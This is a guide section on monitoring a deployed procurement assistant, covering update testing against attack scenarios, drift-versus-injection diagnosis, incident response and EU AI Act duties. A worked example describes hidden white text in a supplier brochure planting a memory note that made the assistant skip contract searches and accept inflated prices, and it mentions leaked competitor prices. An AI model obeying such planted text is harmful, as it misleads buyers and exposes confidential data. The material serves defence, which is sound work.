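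### One update for the procurement assistant

Suppose a new version arrives before the company has restricted the assistant's email tool. The company reuses its 400 questions with known answers and its 65 attack scenarios, with up to 64 adaptive attempts at each scenario. It first runs the old version twice. The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds differs by two between the runs, so the company decides to tolerate a rise of three. The head of purchasing signs the limits before anyone tests the new version.

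| Measure | Limit set in advance | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 400 questions | 90% confidence interval for the change stays above −4 points | 91% | 94% | Pass |
| Unreadable replies among the same 400 | No more than 8 | 2 | 5 | Pass |
| Attack scenarios broken, out of 65 | No more than 3 above the old version | 6 | 14 | Fail |
| Scenarios in which another supplier's prices left the company | None | 0 | 2 | Fail |

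The new version corrects 26 old mistakes and makes 14 new ones, a gain of three points with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 5.6. The rise in unreadable replies could be chance, and the software already asks the model again when it can't read a reply. The attack results are harder to dismiss. The new version failed in ten scenarios where the old version had resisted the attack, and resisted in two where the old version had failed. If the versions were equally resistant, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

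The company refuses the update and keeps the old version, because leaked prices can't be taken back once a supplier has a competitor's, whereas buyers can correct a wrong answer. The head of purchasing might object that three points of accuracy could mean 1,500 more correct answers a day, if the daily work resembles the test questions, while a theft might never happen. The company set the limit before it saw the accuracy gain so that nobody could argue for loosening it afterwards.

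The refusal can be temporary. The company can first restrict the email tool on the old version, check that ordinary work still gets done, and then test the new version with the same restriction. That should stop the two price leaks, but it may not bring the total down from 14 to 9 or fewer, because some attacks only need to alter an answer. The company may therefore also have to adapt the prompt and run all the tests again. If no version has passed by about two months before the provider retires the old one, the company should try another provider's model or run the assistant without its email tool, rather than raise the limit to meet the date.

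## Watching the system in operation and responding to incidents

Refusing an update keeps the model version fixed, but suppliers still send new emails, the assistant writes new notes, and the provider can change its serving software. So someone has to watch the assistant in daily use, and the company has to keep enough evidence to explain what that person sees.

### What to record

Investigators usually start with one bad answer and have to work out what produced it. For each request, the log should hold the model identifier the provider returned, the prompt version, the settings, the retrieved items, the memory notes read or written, the tool calls with their arguments, and every outside address the assistant sent data to. It should also include tool calls that a permission check blocked, since a blocked call may be the first sign of an attack.

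The software should also record where each item came from. "Attachment to an email from this address, received on 14 July" is much more useful to an investigator than "Document 4417". For a memory note, the software should record the session in which it was written and what the system had read in that session by then. An engineer can then trace a suspicious note back to an email, or start from an email and find every note that might derive from it.

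A complete log also contains a second copy of every supplier's prices, which a thief could steal. An AI tool that reads the log can pick up injected text from it, as Grafana's assistant did. The company can reduce both risks by splitting the log in two. The first part holds only identifiers, times and destinations. The second holds the full text in encrypted form. The software records everyone who opens this second part and deletes it after perhaps 30 days.

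In the first part, a hash can replace the text. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, so an engineer can find exact copies of a malicious attachment without keeping its contents. A plain hash gives little protection to a short value such as a price, because anyone can hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this.

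The company should keep the record of where each note in the system's memory came from for as long as it keeps the note, even if it deletes other records sooner. If it deletes all its records after 30 days, an engineer who finds a bad note in September that was saved in July can no longer tell which email planted it.

### Telling a changed model from an attack

A wrong answer can have many causes. Abbas and colleagues list stale evidence, the wrong memory, a request routed to too weak a model, and a silent model update. Badagi and colleagues' diagnostic table gives a first check and a likely cause for each of seven symptoms, but none of the causes is an attack. For example, the table lists a model update as the likely cause of intermittent calls to the wrong tool, but an injected instruction would produce the same symptom.

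The quickest way to narrow the causes down is to find out which requests changed and which didn't.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the fixed test questions shift for everyone at about the same time | Provider change | Compare the returned model identifiers, run the questions on another version or host, and ask the provider |
| The same shift begins when the company releases an edit | The company's own prompt, setting or tool | Undo the edit in a test copy |
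| Only requests that retrieve a certain document go wrong | Changed, outdated or poisoned document | Compare it with a saved copy and find out who edited it |
| Failures follow one sender, file or web page, whoever asks, often with a tool call that the task didn't need | Prompt injection | Extract all the text, including invisible text, and rerun the request without it |
| Failures continue in new conversations for one user or team, after the outside text has gone | Poisoned memory | Rerun with the notes removed, then look up which session wrote them |
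| Identical requests sometimes fail and sometimes succeed | Serving fault or ordinary randomness | Repeat the requests at different hours and compare the results with a null test |

The first row works only if the fixed questions use saved documents and no live memory. If the daily test searches the live contract store, a poisoned contract will lower its score, and the drop will look like a provider change.

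Badagi and colleagues recommend running these tests at least once a day and flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. That threshold is too tight for a small test set. If a set has 50 questions and 10% of answers flip between runs, the score would fall by at least five points by chance in about one comparison in eight.

If the signs point to a document, the same wrong answer can have two causes, according to Badagi and colleagues. Either the search didn't fetch the passage the assistant needed, or it did and the model ignored or contradicted it. The log of retrieved items shows which happened. An answer that cites a source may still be based on a poisoned document, and Abbas and colleagues point out that such an answer can look better supported than one with no source.

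To confirm a cause, the engineer reruns affected requests in a test copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. A few reruns aren't enough to rule out a cause. If a malicious email changes the assistant's behaviour in only 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten reruns will all look normal, and it takes 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

Drift and prompt injection can also cause a fault together. Suppose a contract has contained an injected instruction for a year, and the model always ignored it until a provider change made the model follow it. If the engineer reruns the request on the older version, the fault disappears, which seems to prove that the model is to blame. The fault also disappears if the engineer reruns the request on the new version without the contract. An engineer who stops after the first test will close the incident as ordinary drift and miss the attack,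 so it's worth running both.

### The order of the response

The company should disable the assistant's outbound actions before it knows the cause of an incident, because it can restore an email tool in minutes but can't recall a sent email. The switch has to be in the software that executes tool calls. A hijacked model can ignore a line in the system prompt asking it not to send anything, and an alert that leaves the tool running may come too late, as the warning from Manus did. The switch should also stop the assistant from saving new memory notes.

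Next, the team preserves evidence by suspending automatic deletion and copying the logs, the memory store, the search index and the relevant mail before changing any of them. It then revokes the assistant's credentials and issues new ones, ideally with narrower access. If the assistant can create forwarding rules, calendar entries or scheduled jobs, the team has to check those too, since an attacker could use them to regain access.

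The team then removes the injected text from the mail and shared files first, then from the search index (which holds its own copy of each passage), and finally from memory. If it deleted the memory note while the email was still in the mailbox, the assistant might read the email again and recreate the note. Searching by hash finds only identical files, and the assistant may have paraphrased the instruction in its notes, so the team also has to check the records of what each session read and wrote.

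Restoring an earlier model version doesn't help, because the company's software gives the old version the same notes. Restoring the memory database to an earlier date removes the bad note, but it also removes every legitimate note added since then and leaves the email in place. If the company has fine-tuned a model on answers that the note influenced, the weights may also carry the effect, and the company then needs to restore a version from before the fine-tuning.

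Once the text is gone, the team replays the affected requests with a dummy email tool, tells the buyers which answers have changed, and restores service in stages. It also adds the case to both the ordinary and attack test sets. Badagi and colleagues advise confirming that the enlarged set catches the failure before deploying the fix. The team can check this on the preserved copy of the faulty system.

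### One incident at the procurement assistant

Suppose the company has pinned its model and blocked images, but the assistant can still send free-form email and save its own notes.

At 09:00 on a Tuesday, two alerts are waiting. One reports that the assistant searched the contract store before answering 91% of price questions over the past week, down from its usual 96%. The other is from the logprob monitor, which flagged a change in the pinned model overnight. The obvious first guess is that the provider changed something that made the model search less.

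**09:20.** An engineer runs the 400 fixed questions. Accuracy is 90%, well within normal variation from the usual 91%, and the search rate on those questions is unchanged. A change by the provider large enough to explain the first alert would probably have affected these results too, though the test doesn't rule one out.

**09:45.** The engineer splits the week's 1,000 price questions by supplier. The search rate is still 96% for the 940 questions about other suppliers, but the assistant ran a search for only eight of the 60 questions about supplier C. Supplier C sent a new quotation the previous Monday, and the engineer now mainly suspects that document.

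**10:00.** Nobody knows yet whether this is an attack. The incident lead turns off the email tool and memory writing anyway, and blocks questions about supplier C. Buyers have to send about 250 emails an hour themselves. By 10:40 the team has copied the evidence and replaced the credentials.

**11:00.** The engineer reruns ten of the affected requests three times each under four conditions.

| Condition | Runs that searched the contract store |
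|---|---|
| Everything as logged | 4 of 30 |
| New quotation replaced with a clean one | 5 of 30 |
| Older model version | 3 of 30 |
| Memory notes on supplier C removed | 29 of 30 |

The quotation is innocent, and rolling back the model would have changed nothing.

**11:45.** One note reads "Supplier C has passed its annual price check. No contract search needed." The assistant wrote it in a session ten weeks earlier, after reading a brochure attached to an email from supplier C's domain. The brochure contained an instruction in white text to write the note. The note had little effect until the new quotation arrived, because buyers had rarely asked about supplier C. The lead consults the legal department before anyone accuses the supplier, since someone else could have broken into its mailbox and sent the email.

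**13:00.** To trace the damage, the engineer starts a list with the bad note, then adds every session that read it, every note those sessions wrote, every session that read those notes, and so on until nothing new appears. The final list has six notes and 75 sessions, which sent 23 emails. None contains another supplier's data, but two accept a price higher than the contract price.

**At 14:00**, the team quarantines the brochure and a copy that a buyer had forwarded, deletes the brochure's passages from the search index, and removes the six notes. It repeats the searches that used to return the brochure and gets nothing. It then replays the 75 sessions, and 11 answers change in substance. The affected buyers get corrections, and the legal department handles the two acceptances, which may already bind the company.

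**At 16:00**, the assistant can answer questions about supplier C again. It can also draft emails but not send them, and it now saves a note only when a buyer confirms it. A new attack test uses hidden text in a brochure to plant a note, then asks about prices in a later session. The test uses several versions of the hidden text so that it doesn't depend on one sentence. A new ordinary test gives the assistant a genuine note about a past price check and requires it to search the contract anyway.

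The provider replies the next day that it had moved the model to different hardware. The overnight alert was correct but unrelated to the incident. If the engineer had accepted the first explanation, the assistant would have kept skipping the contract search whenever a buyer asked about supplier C.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The procurement assistant probably isn't one, because comparing quotations isn't among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The same company would face these duties if it built a similar assistant to rank job applicants, which is a listed use. The company might also count as the hiring assistant's provider, even though it rents the model. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a provider is whoever develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own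 name.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties. The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the main requirements for them. The provision that sets these dates doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, which are in a later chapter, so on paper they have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But a company probably has nothing to report under them before the later dates, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply yet.

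| Article | Main duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| 26 | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | The same dates |
| 72 | Run a documented monitoring system throughout the product's life | Provider | Not expressly postponed, but depends on the high-risk rules |
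| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | Not expressly postponed, but depends on the high-risk rules |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both model drift and prompt injection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes unintended changes in a model's outputs caused by an adversary from those with other causes, which is roughly the difference between injection and drift. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the article's cybersecurity part requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It lists attacks such as data poisoning and model evasion but doesn't name prompt injection, though its general wording seems broad enough to include it. It requires only measures appropriate to the risk.

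The European Commission's *Article 26* (May 2026 version) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so a company that wants the provider's records should arrange access to them in its contract.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to systematically collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. One reason for the duty, according to the Commission's *Recital 155*, is the risk from systems that continue to "learn". An assistant that saves notes will change in a comparable way, although its weights stay the same.

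The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority, but under the Omnibus they go to the Commission's AI Office in most cases where one company developed both the model and the system.

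Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting a poisoned note could affect that evaluation. Turning off the email tool is easier to defend, especially since Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that presents a risk. A provider of a high-risk system should therefore disable outbound actions, copy the evidence and inform the authority before it cleans the memory.

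It's less clear which incidents count as serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold as vague. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 August. The September 2026 version of FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final guidance had not appeared. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning as one purpose of reporting, which is some reason to report doubtful cases.

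A model update could also bring an older system under the Act. High-risk systems already in use when the new rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Before replacing the underlying model, the company should ask a lawyer whether that counts as a significant change. The Omnibus sets a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

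Other laws matter more for the procurement assistant. If the 23 emails had exposed personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation would have required the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Leaking supplier B's prices could also breach a confidentiality clause in supplier B's contract.

### Guidance without legal force

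The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The report, based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, calls monitoring after deployment "crucial". It sets out categories of monitoring and the gaps in each, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly ask for guidance on methods. A company can use the report to check what its own monitoring has overlooked, but not as a procedure to follow.

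OWASP's entry on prompt injection is more practical, though it covers prevention more than response. It recommends least privilege, human approval for risky actions, clear separation of outside content, and regular attack tests. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection. Incident records that use its names for techniques are easier to compare with other companies' reports.

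The company has to follow these documents only if a contract or a regulator requires it. The procedure described here for telling drift from attack is also advice. No published study has measured how often engineers who follow such a procedure find the right cause.
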